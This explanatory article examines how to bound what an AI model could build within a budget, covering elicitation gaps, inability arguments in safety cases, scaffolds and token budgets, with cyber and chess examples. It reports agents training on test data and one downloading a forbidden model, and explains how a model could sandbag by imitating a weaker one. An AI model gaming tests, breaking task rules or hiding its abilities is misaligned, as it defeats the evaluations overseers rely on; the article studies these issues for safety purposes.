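# Upper bounds on what an AI model could build within a resource budget

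## What does it mean to say that a model cannot build something within a budget?

An upper bound on what an AI model could build is a claim that nobody who starts from the model and uses no more than a stated amount of resources can produce something that does a certain job well enough. Companies that train large language models (programs that learn from large amounts of text and then produce text, including computer code) rely on such claims when they justify releasing a model by saying it could not help anyone cause a disaster. The usual evidence is a test in which the model tries the job and fails, but a model that does a job badly may still be able to write a program or train a second model that does it well.

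Chess is an everyday example. *Chess Puzzles* (2025), by the research group Epoch AI, describes a set of 100 positions with one best move each. A model can write up to a million tokens (word fragments) on each position before it answers. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, finds the right move 21% of the time, according to Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.6*. A human player rated 1700 found the right move in 9 of 19 puzzles sampled from the same set.

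In *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?*, Acher and Jézéquel (2026) asked AI coding agents to write chess programs in 17 programming languages and gave them no advice about chess. The strongest of the 34 results came from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Opus 4.6 or 4.7. It took three prompts and cost $7.74 at list prices. It reached an Elo rating of 2096, give or take 132, against a fixed panel of opponents, which is the strength of a good club player. A lead of 100 Elo points means winning roughly two games in three.

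These figures don't measure the gap between doing a task and building something that does it, because puzzles and whole games are different tests. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) makes a cleaner comparison. A language model wrote the rules of Connect Four as a program, and a standard search procedure used that program to look ahead and choose moves. The program with search beat the same language model choosing its own moves by 29 games to 1. All the model calls in the paper cost about $2 in total.

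### Routes, budgets and the ceiling

A construction route is a way of using a model and other resources to produce a working result. The shortest route is to prompt the model, which means asking it for the result. A builder can also wrap the model in a scaffold, which is software that gives it tools, memory and a procedure for working through a task. Another route is to fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a chosen task or body of data. Finally, the builder can have the model write a separate program or train another model.

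Testers already do some of this when they use prompting, tools, more computation or further training to get a model to perform as well as it can, which they call elicitation. The elicitation gap is the difference between the performance a test measured and what the same model achieves with better elicitation. The idea fits building less neatly, because the finished product may run without the original model.

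The resource budget is the set of stated limits on compute, time, money, data, labour and access. A route fits the budget only if it stays within every limit. For example, a route that costs $50 but takes a year of an expert's time does not fit a budget of $1,000 and a week.

The model's ceiling at budget B is the best score over all routes that cost at most B. In symbols:

C(B) = max { s(r) : r ∈ R and c(r) ≤ B }

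Here R is the set of all routes, c(r) is what route r costs, and s(r) is the score of whatever it produces. (If scores creep towards a limit that no route quite reaches, that limit takes the place of the maximum.)

A lower bound is a level of performance that some route has reached, and an upper bound is a level that no route within the budget can exceed. The ceiling is the lowest upper bound. Some upper bounds are easy to find but useless, such as a score of 100 on a test marked out of 100. A useful upper bound lies below the pass mark, τ, which is the score at which people start to worry.

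Building something that scores τ or more within the budget proves that *there is* a route r with c(r) ≤ B and s(r) ≥ τ, so C(B) ≥ τ whatever happened on other routes. Saying that the model cannot do this means claiming that *for every* route r with c(r) ≤ B, s(r) < τ. This claim is the negation of the first. One example is enough to prove the first claim, but failures prove the second only if they cover all of R, and nobody has a complete list of the routes in R.

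*AutoHarness* (Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues, 2026) reports results for three ways of using Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small Google model, to play 16 one-player text games, with an average reward between 0 and 1. Playing directly, the model scored 0.673. With a scaffold it had written itself, which rejects illegal moves and asks the model again, it scored 0.745. When it wrote a complete program for each game, refined over about 89 rounds on average, the programs scored 0.870 without running a language model. GPT-5.2, a larger OpenAI model, scored 0.844 at its high reasoning setting. Testing only direct play would have given a correct lower bound of 0.673 but a poor idea of the ceiling, and 0.870 is also only a lower bound.

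### A toy table

As an invented example, suppose a job is scored out of 100, the pass mark is 75, and a tester has tried four routes.

| Route | Cost | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ask the model directly | $10 | 20 |
| Put the model in a scaffold with tools and retries | $100 | 45 |
| Fine-tune the model on examples of the job | $1,000 | 40 |
| Have the model train a small specialised model | $5,000 | 90 |

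If we assume for now that these four routes are the only ones, the ceiling is 20 with a budget of $50. It rises to 45 at $100 and stays there until $5,000, where it rises to 90. Fine-tuning becomes affordable at $1,000 but doesn't raise the ceiling, because it gives a worse result than the scaffold, which is still available.

The ceiling never falls as the budget grows, because the model can still build anything it could build with less. But the ceiling need not rise smoothly. A tester who raised spending from $100 to $4,000 would see no improvement and could easily conclude that the model had reached its limit.

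Suppose the tester overlooked one route, which is to have the model write an ordinary program that costs $300 and scores 80. The tester's claim that the model could not reach 75 for $1,000 was then false, even though every measurement in the table was correct. The ceiling at $1,000 was 80, and the tester had computed only the best score among the listed routes, which is a lower bound on C(B).

Adding routes to the list has limited value because routes can be combined. Putting the fine-tuned model inside the scaffold is another route, and it costs about $1,100. It could score 50 or 85, and we can't tell which from the scores of 40 and 45 that the two routes got separately.

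### What a precise claim has to fix

The claim "This model cannot build a strong chess program" is too vague to be true or false until someone specifies at least five things.

Whether a model can build something within a budget depends partly on the target and its pass mark. Lou and colleagues' programs beat GPT-5.2 at its high setting on average, but game by game they won 3, lost 5 and tied 8, so they pass if the mark is the average and fail if it is the number of games won against those lost. The measure also has to reflect how well the program does its job. Aguilar Martín studied a program that left out one rarely used rule of a board game. It predicted every sampled move correctly but scored only 40.4% against an opponent that had the full rules, where an even match gives 49.5%. The result can also depend on who measures it. In the chess study, the agent that wrote an engine in assembly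 language rated it at 2481 Elo, while Acher and Jézéquel measured 1403.

A budget should set separate limits for building a program and running it, and should count human labour as well as money. Two of the chess engines, one written in the typesetting language TeX and one in the deliberately awkward language Brainfuck, play legal chess but take more than 30 seconds a move and forfeit on a tournament clock. The $7.74 figure for the best engine excludes the work of the person who installed missing tools and reported errors back to the agent.

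Whether a model can build something within a budget can depend entirely on the starting materials. In *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) trained a model of about 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) that plays at 2697 on a scale tied to the chess site Lichess. They built it around Leela, an existing chess network of near-superhuman strength, and began its training with 15,000 sample explanations from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. After that first stage, the model was rated 1782 with Leela and 514 without it, and 514 is also the rating they report for a model that lost all of its games. The sample explanations were replaceable, since a version that learned from the output of a conventional chess engine instead reached 2115 at the same stage. So a claim about what someone could build with GPT-5.6 Sol depends heavily on whether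 Leela is freely available. If it is, the cheapest way to get strong chess play is to download Leela, with no contribution from the language model.

Agents take such shortcuts without being told to. When asked for a chess engine in the programming language Rust, OpenAI's agent Codex imported a library that already implemented the rules and wrote only the search and evaluation. Whether that counts as building a chess engine depends on whether the terms of the claim allow imported libraries.

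A claim that a model cannot build something also needs a date, because new models make old claims about "AI" outdated. In *LLM CHESS* (2025), a benchmark in which language models play full games, the best model peaked at 758 Elo. By October 2026, Bhaskar and colleagues had put GPT-5.6 Sol at 2071 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at 2201, playing directly. The scales differ, so the gap between the scores means little, but chess is no longer a good example of something language models do badly in general. A claim about one fixed model also becomes outdated, since scaffolds improve and the same money buys more computation.

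Finally, the claim depends on the required reliability. A route that costs $10 and works one time in ten does not meet a 90% reliability requirement. With a larger budget, however, the builder can repeat the route until it works. Allowing up to 22 attempts costs at most $220 and succeeds about 90% of the time, provided that the attempts are independent and the builder can recognise a success.

With all five settled, a claim might read: as of October 2026, nobody who starts from model M and free software other than chess programs, with $1,000 of computing and one programmer for one week, has at least a 10% chance of producing a program that reaches 2500 Elo against Acher and Jézéquel's panel at their time limits. This claim may be false, but everyone can agree on what would refute it.

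### Safety cases and inability arguments

People deciding whether to release a model most need such claims. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) borrows a practice from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A safety case lays out, claim by claim, the reasons for believing that a system will probably not do serious damage in the setting where its developer wants to use it, over a stated period that the paper calls the deployment window. The simplest argument to include in a safety case is an inability argument, which holds that the system is safe because it cannot cause the harm in question. The UK AI Security Institute's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments* points out that people rely on this argument implicitly whenever they use capability tests to show that a system is safe.

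A control argument relies on monitoring and restrictions to stop a system that might do harm if left alone, so it does not have to show that the system is incapable of harm. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024) applies this distinction between control and inability to scheming, which it defines as an AI system covertly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend. One of its inability arguments is that the system cannot scheme. Another is that the system could not cause unacceptable harm by scheming even if nobody tried to prevent it. Neither argument relies on safeguards, so both depend entirely on what the system can do.

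That is why an inability argument needs the ceiling. Suppose a catastrophe requires a score of at least τ, and the people or systems that might cause it have at most budget B. The catastrophe is then ruled out if C(B) < τ, which a high lower bound or a long run of failed tests does not show. Clymer and colleagues ask only that the probability of catastrophe be below some threshold, such as 0.1%. Since the catastrophe can happen only if C(B) ≥ τ, it is enough to show that the probability of C(B) ≥ τ is below that threshold.

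Their standard inability argument begins with a red team, people hired to look for the most dangerous thing anyone could make a system do. The red team lists strategies for causing harm and designs proxy tasks, which are easier tasks that the system would have to be able to do to carry out those strategies. The developer then shows that the system fails the proxy tasks even after fine-tuning, that fine-tuning reliably brings out such abilities, and that the system will keep failing the tasks throughout the deployment window.

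The argument so far covers only strategies already on the list. The developer must also argue that the red team is "sufficiently competitive" with users and with the AI system itself at finding strategies. Clymer and colleagues concede that this could be hard to justify, because red teams will probably not find the best scaffold for any given task. Their wording relaxes the demand somewhat, since it covers only the strategies that real users or the system would find before the window closes, rather than all possible strategies. The developer still has to set an upper bound on what those strategies could achieve, including the ones the red team missed.

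## Why does a failed attempt not show that nothing could be built?

Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that repeated failures never prove a model incapable, even when skilled people run the tests, at least while testers judge the model only by its observed behaviour. If they are right, a developer who cannot list every strategy cannot make up for that with more testing of this kind.

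A model that finds a security flaw in a piece of software has shown that it can find such flaws. When it finds nothing, the tester doesn't know whether it lacks the ability or she used it badly, because there is no principled way to check that she got the best possible performance from the model. More training, a different scaffold or a method nobody has thought of yet might turn the failure into a success. On a test of exploiting buffer overflows (a common kind of memory error), GPT-4 Turbo at first succeeded on 5% of the flaws. With a new scaffold from the Naptime project, it succeeded on 71% at the first attempt and on all of them with repeated attempts.

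Testing each component skill of a dangerous job separately doesn't solve this problem. A model can learn a missing skill from instructions and examples it reads while working, so a model that narrowly fails every component test might still complete the whole job.

Barnett and Thiergart say that a failure is not strong evidence of inability *on its own*, so it could still be some evidence, or strong evidence when combined with other assumptions. They also concede that testing could settle the narrower question of what attackers could get a model to do, which is all testers need to know to assess misuse. If testers are better than attackers at searching for dangerous uses, their failure to find any is informative. To be better, they may need advantages such as a version of the model without safety training, or permission to fine-tune when attackers have none. Testers lose these advantages if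 someone steals the model. Barnett and Thiergart think this approach could work in principle but that current evaluations fall well short of it. They don't extend the concession to a model acting on its own, which might make better use of its abilities than any tester did.

### How much a run of failures shows

Suppose a tester runs one fixed procedure n times, and each run independently has the same unknown chance p of success. The chance that all n runs fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The tester can rule out any value of p that would make this chance smaller than 5%. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So if 100 runs all fail, the tester can be 95% confident that the success rate is below about 3%.

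That upper bound is valid, but a 3% success rate is high for someone who can keep trying. At that rate, a builder with 1,000 tries would expect about 30 successes, and the chance of getting none is less than one in ten trillion. The true rate might also be zero, and a hundred failures aren't enough to tell whether it is zero or 3%.

To be reassured about a builder with 1,000 tries, the tester needs a much tighter bound. The chance of at least one success in 1,000 tries is at most 1,000 × p, so holding it to 5% means showing that p is below 0.00005. Setting 3/n equal to 0.00005 gives n = 60,000. The general rule is about 60 failed runs for every try the builder can afford. If each run costs $10, the builder spends $10,000 and the tester has to spend $600,000. (As with any repeated route, the builder has to be able to recognise a success.)

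All of this applies to only one procedure. A tester who has asked a model for good chess moves 60,000 times, and failed each time, has still never tried having it write a chess program.

A tester could respond by trying a different procedure each time. Suppose she picks 100 procedures at random from a catalogue of 10,000, and all of them fail. By the same arithmetic, she can conclude that fewer than about 3% of the catalogue works, which still allows for nearly 300 working procedures. Random sampling estimates how common working procedures are, but the upper bound depends on the best one. A builder needs only one working procedure and will not be choosing at random.

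What would a tester have to know before failures could support an upper bound on the model itself? Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, give a formula that makes this fairly clear. They place danger on a single scale. The model's true level is yₜ, and ŷ is the highest level that the tests detect. The tests have a sensitivity r(y), which is the rate at which they pick up a model's ability to reach level y. The probability that the tests detect nothing above some level x is then

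F(x) = exp( −∫ r(u) du ), with the integral running from x to yₜ.

In this model a test cannot detect an ability that isn't there, so ŷ is never higher than yₜ. The average error, E[ŷ] − yₜ, is therefore zero or negative, so tests either measure the danger correctly or underestimate it.

If the sensitivity is a constant k, the formula implies that with 95% probability the true level is at most 3/k above the highest level detected. So failures give an upper bound to someone who knows how sensitive the tests are, including at levels she has never seen the model reach. If none of her procedures could bring out an ability at some level, the sensitivity there is zero, and failing to detect the ability is no evidence that the model lacks it. Bova and colleagues say that judging the relative sensitivity of tests is difficult in such a young field, and that putting accurate numbers on F will usually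 be hard.

### Ten hours on one chip

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents a real building job with a budget of ten hours on a single H100, an Nvidia chip for training and running AI models. The job was post-training, which turns a base model (one that has only learned to continue text) into a model that answers questions and follows instructions. The study used four base models with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters and seven benchmarks covering mathematics, programming, science, health advice, creative writing and function calling (writing correct commands for other software). In each run, the agent had to get one base model to score as high as possible on one benchmark.

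The agents had internet access but no starter code, no training data and no human help. The rules forbade them to train on the test questions, alter the scoring program or start from any model except the one supplied. A separate AI model checked each run's code for violations, and a run that broke the rules received the untrained model's score. The chip time cost at most about $30 per run at rental prices.

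The best agent, Claude Code with Opus 4.6, averaged 23.2%. The untrained base models averaged 7.5%, and the developers' own post-trained versions averaged 51.1%. The average gives more weight to benchmarks on which the developers' post-training had helped least. The agent's gain is less impressive than it looks, because the base models reached 18.1% without training when the prompt included a few worked examples. Many of the base models' failures came from answering in the wrong format.

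On narrow targets, though, agents sometimes beat the official versions. One agent trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to 89% on function calling, against 67% for Google's own version. SmolLM3-3B reached 91%, against 84% for its official version. Gemma also reached 33% on a set of graduate-level science questions, against 31%, but the set has 448 questions, so the difference could easily be chance. The function-calling gains are larger, but the agents trained for one benchmark, while the official models have to be good at many things. GPT-5.1 Codex Max, the OpenAI model that trained Gemma to 89%, also repeatedly trained on the function-calling test data in other runs. The checker should have caught such runs, but Rank and colleagues acknowledge that it sometimes misses them and sometimes flags legitimate ones.

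Opus 4.6's score of 23.2% is not the most it could have achieved in ten hours. Downloading the official model, an obvious option, would have scored 51.1% in a few minutes. Only the rules exclude this, and Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, did it anyway in one run after its own training attempts had failed.

The agents also didn't use all the time and methods the rules allowed. Many stopped long before their ten-hour limit, some after two or three hours. When Rank and colleagues allowed 20 hours, agents often stopped before the tenth. Every agent relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning (training on examples of good answers), and only the Claude agents tried reinforcement learning, where the model learns from whether its answers are right.

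More reasoning did not reliably help either. GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored 19.7 at its medium reasoning setting and 17.2 at its high setting, which used almost twice as many tokens. Changing the scaffold made a much bigger difference, so a tester who varied only the reasoning setting might conclude too soon that the model had reached its limit. The medium-setting score of 19.7 came from OpenAI's own scaffold. In OpenCode, an open-source scaffold, the same model scored 7.7, barely above the untrained baseline of 7.5. Someone who had tested only with OpenCode would have concluded that GPT-5.1 Codex Max could hardly do post-training at all.

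### The same budget with a different procedure

*TrainExplorer* (2026) describes a system that keeps the ten-hour, one-chip budget but changes how the agent works. The design responds to two reported weaknesses of ordinary agents: they tend to stay with the first training method they try, and they change several things at once, so they can't tell which change helped.

In the new system, a planning agent picks candidate methods for the task from a library based on more than 300 research papers. A second agent proposes one change to the current training recipe, such as a new source of data or a different training method. A third writes the code and runs the experiment. A fourth compares the result with the previous recipe's and records what the change did, and the cycle repeats. Because each round changes only one component, a rise or fall in the score points to that change as the cause.

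With the model GLM-5.2 playing all four parts, this system scored 39.02. That is far above the 23.2 that Opus 4.6 had reached, but the comparison says nothing about what the test of Opus 4.6 missed, because the models are different. The same goes for Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 36.23 on the same benchmark. A newer model may just be better at the job. Evidence of missed ability has to come from one model that scores differently under different procedures, as in these four cases:

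| Model | One procedure | Another procedure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Code: 17.1 | OpenCode: 17.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | OpenCode: 14.9 | Gemini CLI: 18.1 |
| GPT-5.1 Codex Max | OpenCode: 7.7 | Codex CLI: 19.7 |
| GLM-5.2 | Claude Code: 31.7 | *TrainExplorer*: 39.0 |

For GLM-5.2, then, an ordinary test with Claude Code missed at least 7.3 points that the same model could deliver on the same chip in the same ten hours. Part of the reason seems to be that Claude Code changed its training method or data source between consecutive training runs only 9.5% of the time, against 37.5% for the new system. On competition mathematics, Claude Code's best score stopped improving after five hours, while the new system's best score went from 13.3% to 33.3% in the second half. A flat curve over those last five hours looks very much like a ceiling to anyone who has only Claude Code's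 results. (The test has only 30 questions, so the exact size of the rise is uncertain.)

I would put the 7.3 points down as probably real, for a reason outside the paper itself. *TrainExplorer*

 repeats the final scoring of each model three times, which doesn't measure how much the outcome varies from one ten-hour search to the next. Rank and colleagues did repeat whole runs for many agents, and the standard deviations of the overall score ranged from about 1 to 4.5 points. A gap of 7.3 is larger than that. The gap of 1.2 between Claude Code and Meta-Train, another automated system that used GLM-5.2 and scored 32.86, is not.

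Whether the budget stayed the same depends on what it covers. The ten hours include planning, data processing, training and evaluation, but the paper's list of budgeted steps doesn't mention building the library. A claim that limits only chip time would have to count 39.02 as within budget, but one that also limits preparation and human labour might not. The library matters to the result. On the smallest base model, removing the planning stage that uses it cut the score from 37.8 to 32.5, slightly below Claude Code's 33.0.

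The result of 39.02 is still well below the official models' 51.1, and it is another lower bound. Neither paper indicates how much higher the next procedure could get.

### A model that imitates a weaker one

The argument so far has assumed that the model is trying, but a model might deliberately underperform on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) proves that, under certain assumptions, no test of behaviour alone can distinguish a sandbagging model from a weaker one.

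Mahran describes an agent by the inputs it can tell apart. Inputs the agent can't tell apart belong to the same cell, and the cells together form the agent's partition. Agent B is at least as sharp as agent C if every cell of B lies inside a single cell of C, which means that B can tell apart any two inputs that C can, and perhaps others.

In Mahran's worked example, each input is a solution to a problem. Its reasoning is either valid or flawed, and its final answer is a digit from 0 to 9, which makes 20 possible inputs. Let C be an agent that reads only the final answer. It has ten cells, each containing a valid and a flawed solution with the same answer. Let B read both the reasoning and the answer, so that it has 20 cells. B can imitate C as follows:

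1. B works out what C would perceive. Write P_B(s) for what B perceives when given input s, and P_C(s) for what C perceives. Because B's cells fit inside C's, there is a rule h that turns one into the other: P_C(s) = h(P_B(s)). In the example, h simply ignores the reasoning.
2. C's reply depends only on what C perceives, so C follows some rule E and replies E(P_C(s)).
3. B applies the same rule to the result of the first step and replies E(h(P_B(s))), which equals E(P_C(s)).

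B now gives the same reply as C to every input, so even a cleverer evaluator couldn't tell them apart by their replies.

Imitation in the other direction fails because an agent cannot fake a distinction that it doesn't draw. Suppose agent D misreads every 8 as a 3. It has to give the same reply to two solutions that differ only in that one has an 8 where the other has a 3. If no single reply is acceptable for both and the tester tries both, D must fail at least once. Passing a suitable test therefore shows that a model draws at least the distinctions the test requires. Failing shows that it lacks one of them only if it was cooperating, since a model can hide distinctions that it draws.

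The proof assumes that each reply depends only on the current input, including any random seed, and not on earlier test questions. It also assumes that the tester sees only the replies of an unchanged model, and that B knows how C behaves and can compute C's replies. Mahran shows that a suitable rule exists, but not that a real model could find it or would use it.

The theorem also concerns the ability to tell inputs apart, not competence at a task. A program that copies its input tells all inputs apart but doesn't solve the problems it is given. If two inputs have no correct answer in common, a model must tell them apart to answer both correctly, but telling them apart isn't enough. So the theorem gives no reason to think that any particular model has a hidden ability to build things.

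Being sharp enough isn't demanding for language models either, since a model that can repeat its prompt can already tell every prompt apart. The imitation is the demanding part, and the theory doesn't model how hard it is. The rest is close to a point of logic, that two agents with identical replies look identical to anyone who sees only the replies. It still matters for safety cases, because a developer who argues from failed behavioural tests alone has to assume that the model cooperated.

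A model that always behaved like a weaker one would be no more dangerous than the weaker one. But Mahran's results also hold for a restricted set of inputs, so a model could match the weaker one on every test question and behave differently on inputs it receives only after release.

Fine-tuning partly avoids this problem because it changes the model, so the theorem doesn't apply. Mahran cites experiments in which researchers trained models to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password. Fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations often restored the ability. Barnett and Thiergart accept that this might work where people can supply the training examples, but they doubt that it works for abilities beyond those of humans, since nobody can demonstrate, for example, how to find a kind of security flaw that no human has discovered.

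## How much do measured abilities rise when more is spent?

A tester who can't be sure of getting the best out of a model might still be able to allow for how much earlier tests missed. If past models usually turned out to be twice as good as their first tests suggested, she could treat a new model as twice as good as its score. This would give her a safety margin between measured performance and the level she regards as dangerous. The approach depends on how large these shortfalls, called elicitation gaps, have been, and on whether the gaps of old models help predict those of new ones.

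GPT-4 Turbo's score on Meta's benchmark CyberSecEval 2 rose from 5% to 71% with the Naptime scaffold. The original test gave models the source code of a small program and asked for an input that would exploit a flaw in it. The models had to reply with only the answer, without any reasoning. Meta's researchers concluded from the low scores that the language models of the time were unlikely to disrupt this kind of attack or defence. Glazunov and Brand (2024), the Google security researchers who described Naptime, gave the model tools for browsing the code, running scripts and watching the program as it ran, and allowed up to 16 steps per attempt. With ten attempts, GPT-4 Turbo achieved a perfect score.

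Simply repeating Meta's prompt would not have revealed the gap. GPT-4 Turbo reached only 0.20 out of 1 with 20 attempts using that prompt. Every success was a partial solution worth half marks, so Glazunov and Brand expected the score to level off at about 0.50 with more attempts.

The gap also varied widely between models. Given 20 attempts in each condition, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.21 with the scaffold and 0.19 without it. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 0.26 with the scaffold, and 0.72 once the prompt included a sentence telling it to find a vulnerability and exploit it.

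### Units for the gap

GPT-4 Turbo's gap was 66 percentage points at the first attempt. Percentage points are the simplest unit, but a model that starts at 90% can gain at most 10, however much of its ability the test missed.

The rise can also be measured as a ratio of task lengths. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model completes with a given probability, usually 50% or 80%. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, Lyptus Research measured a horizon of 3.1 hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex with a budget of two million tokens per task, and 10.5 hours, or 3.4 times as long, with ten million. This scale has no fixed maximum, but testers need tasks long enough to measure the longer horizon.

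A third unit comes from Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They asked how much more computation a developer would have to spend on training to get the same improvement, and called the answer the compute-equivalent gain. To calculate it:

1. Take a model trained with an amount of computation C, and measure its performance.
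2. Add the improvement, such as a new tool or a better prompt, and measure the performance again. Call this p*.
3. Estimate C′, the training computation that a model without the improvement would need to reach p*.
4. The compute-equivalent gain is C′/C.

Toolformer, a small model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat the much larger GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge and mathematics. Davidson and colleagues estimated that GPT-3 had used 20 times as much training computation. Since GPT-3 still did worse, a model without tools would have needed more than 20 times Toolformer's training computation to match it.

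In "AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining", Davidson and colleagues surveyed techniques for improving a model after its initial training. They expressed each gain as the multiple of training computation that would produce the same improvement. Most gains were above 5, and some were above 20. Fine-tuning typically used less than 1% of the original training computation, so many people other than the developer could do it. Davidson and colleagues therefore suggested a safety buffer, in which developers introduce protective measures before a model reaches the level they regard as dangerous.

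These figures are now out of date, and they were rough even in 2023. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and had little confidence in any single estimate. The gain also depends on the test. Training a model to follow human instructions had a gain of more than 3,900 on tests of instruction following, but none on many other language tests. Davidson and colleagues also did not know how large the gain would be from combining several improvements, which matters to a builder who can use all of them.

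### What $36 could buy in 2025

*Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) fixed a budget, then looked for the best way to use it. The attacker had eight hours on an H100 chip, worth less than $36, and no help from a stronger model or outside data. The model was Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, which anyone can download. The test consisted of 36 exercises from a capture-the-flag competition for high-school students. In each exercise, the solver has to find hidden text by breaking a prepared program or system.

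The model solved 58% of the exercises on average with one attempt. Wei and colleagues then tried five kinds of improvement:

- repeating the attempt
- allowing more steps within each attempt
- having the model rewrite the prompt after each failure
- fine-tuning the model on 33 of its own successful runs
- having the model redesign its scaffold

The best result was a success rate above 81%, which is at least 23 percentage points higher than the baseline, or a relative gain of more than 40%. Rewriting the prompt worked best. Fine-tuning and redesigning the scaffold used up much of the budget before the attack began, but they matter when an attacker has only one chance, such as when a login page locks after a few wrong guesses.

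In earlier tests, more attempts and more steps brought smaller and smaller gains, and the agents often got stuck repeating the same command. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026 by the UK AI Security Institute and the security company Irregular, reported that the performance of many older models levelled off quickly, while models released since November 2025 could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than testers usually allowed.

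### Larger token budgets

A capability curve plots performance against the computation a model may use on each task. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues measured such curves for AISI in June 2026. They tested six models (Anthropic's Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4) on five benchmarks covering software, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge. They also used existing data from two tests of cyberattack skills, for a total of 12 models and seven benchmarks.

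All the models on the five main benchmarks worked in the same simple scaffold. When a run grew too long for a model to read at once, the model replaced the earlier part with a summary (compaction). A model could submit up to 999 answers per run. In one condition the system reported whether each answer was right, and in the other it confirmed only that the answer had been saved. Each model made five runs per task in each condition. A run counted as a success if any of its answers was right, even in the condition without feedback on correctness, so the scores apply to a builder who can recognise a correct answer.

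The table gives the average gain when the budget rises from what testers usually allow to what the study allowed. Where the usual budget is a range, the table uses its upper end. The last column divides each gain by the base-10 logarithm of the increase in budget, which makes the gains easier to compare.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Budget in the study | Gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
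| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | about 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | about 1 |

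Per tenfold increase in budget, the gain on TerminalBench is one of the largest in the table. The total gain was only 1.3 points because the usual budget was already nearly three quarters of the budget in the study. McFadyen and colleagues counted a curve as flat if it was rising by less than one point per tenfold increase at the limit. By that standard, all six models were still improving on TerminalBench. On HealthBench, all six had levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens.

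The other three benchmarks gave mixed results. On FrontierMath, Opus 4 and GPT-5 levelled off early while the later models generally kept improving, but the study used only 12 FrontierMath problems. On Humanity's Last Exam, no model levelled off within the usual budget, but most did before five million tokens. Models that found out whether their answers were right gained 15.5 points on that exam, and the others gained 8.3. On SWE-Bench Pro, some curves were just above the threshold and others just below it.

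The cyber tests had larger token limits. On a set of 71 capture-the-flag tasks, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens. On The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, three of five models were still improving at 100 million. The other two had levelled off, Sonnet 4.5 probably because it had reached the limit of its ability, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview after completing most of the steps. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, which covers seven models up to February 2026, reports no plateau on either The Last Ones or a smaller exercise, with gains of up to 59% between 10 and 100 million tokens.

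AISI's *More compute, more capability* (July 2026) found that models solved about 8% of the narrow cyber tasks only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more, and some took up to 50 million. The estimated 80% time horizon at the frontier rose from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task to about 14 hours with 50 million. Longer tasks generally need more tokens, so a small budget cuts them off first and makes the horizon look shorter than it is.

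A larger budget of this kind is not expensive for a builder. AISI's March post puts the average cost of a run with a 50-million-token limit at about $10, and the maximum below $60. It also says that success rates rise roughly with the logarithm of the budget. In its example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens might succeed 30% of the time at 50 million, so a 25-fold increase adds 25 points. If that trend continued, two more such increases would bring the model to 80%, at about 31 billion tokens. At AISI's prices, that run would cost between $6,000 and $40,000. Nobody knows whether the trend would continue that far, but the cost alone would not stop a determined attacker.

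### Gains that don't come from spending more

In September 2026 the organisation ARC Prize tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a collection of puzzle games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. As ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains, it used two scaffolds, which it calls harnesses. In the Standard harness, Astra carried forward only the notes that it chose to keep. In the Provider Adapter harness, it also kept its hidden reasoning from one move to the next, and used compaction when the conversation grew long. These are some of the results at different reasoning settings:

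| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 35.2% for $49,791 | 96.7% for $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% for $38,166 | 98.0% for $21,298 |
| High | 54.8% for $40,705 | 99.9% for $18,817 |
| Max | 62.7% for $26,098 | 98.6% for $17,332 |

Astra's best run in the Provider Adapter harness scored 37 points higher than its best run in the Standard harness and cost about $7,000 less. Within the Standard harness, the most expensive run scored 35.2% and the cheapest 62.7%, so plotting these scores against cost would make it look as if spending more made Astra worse.

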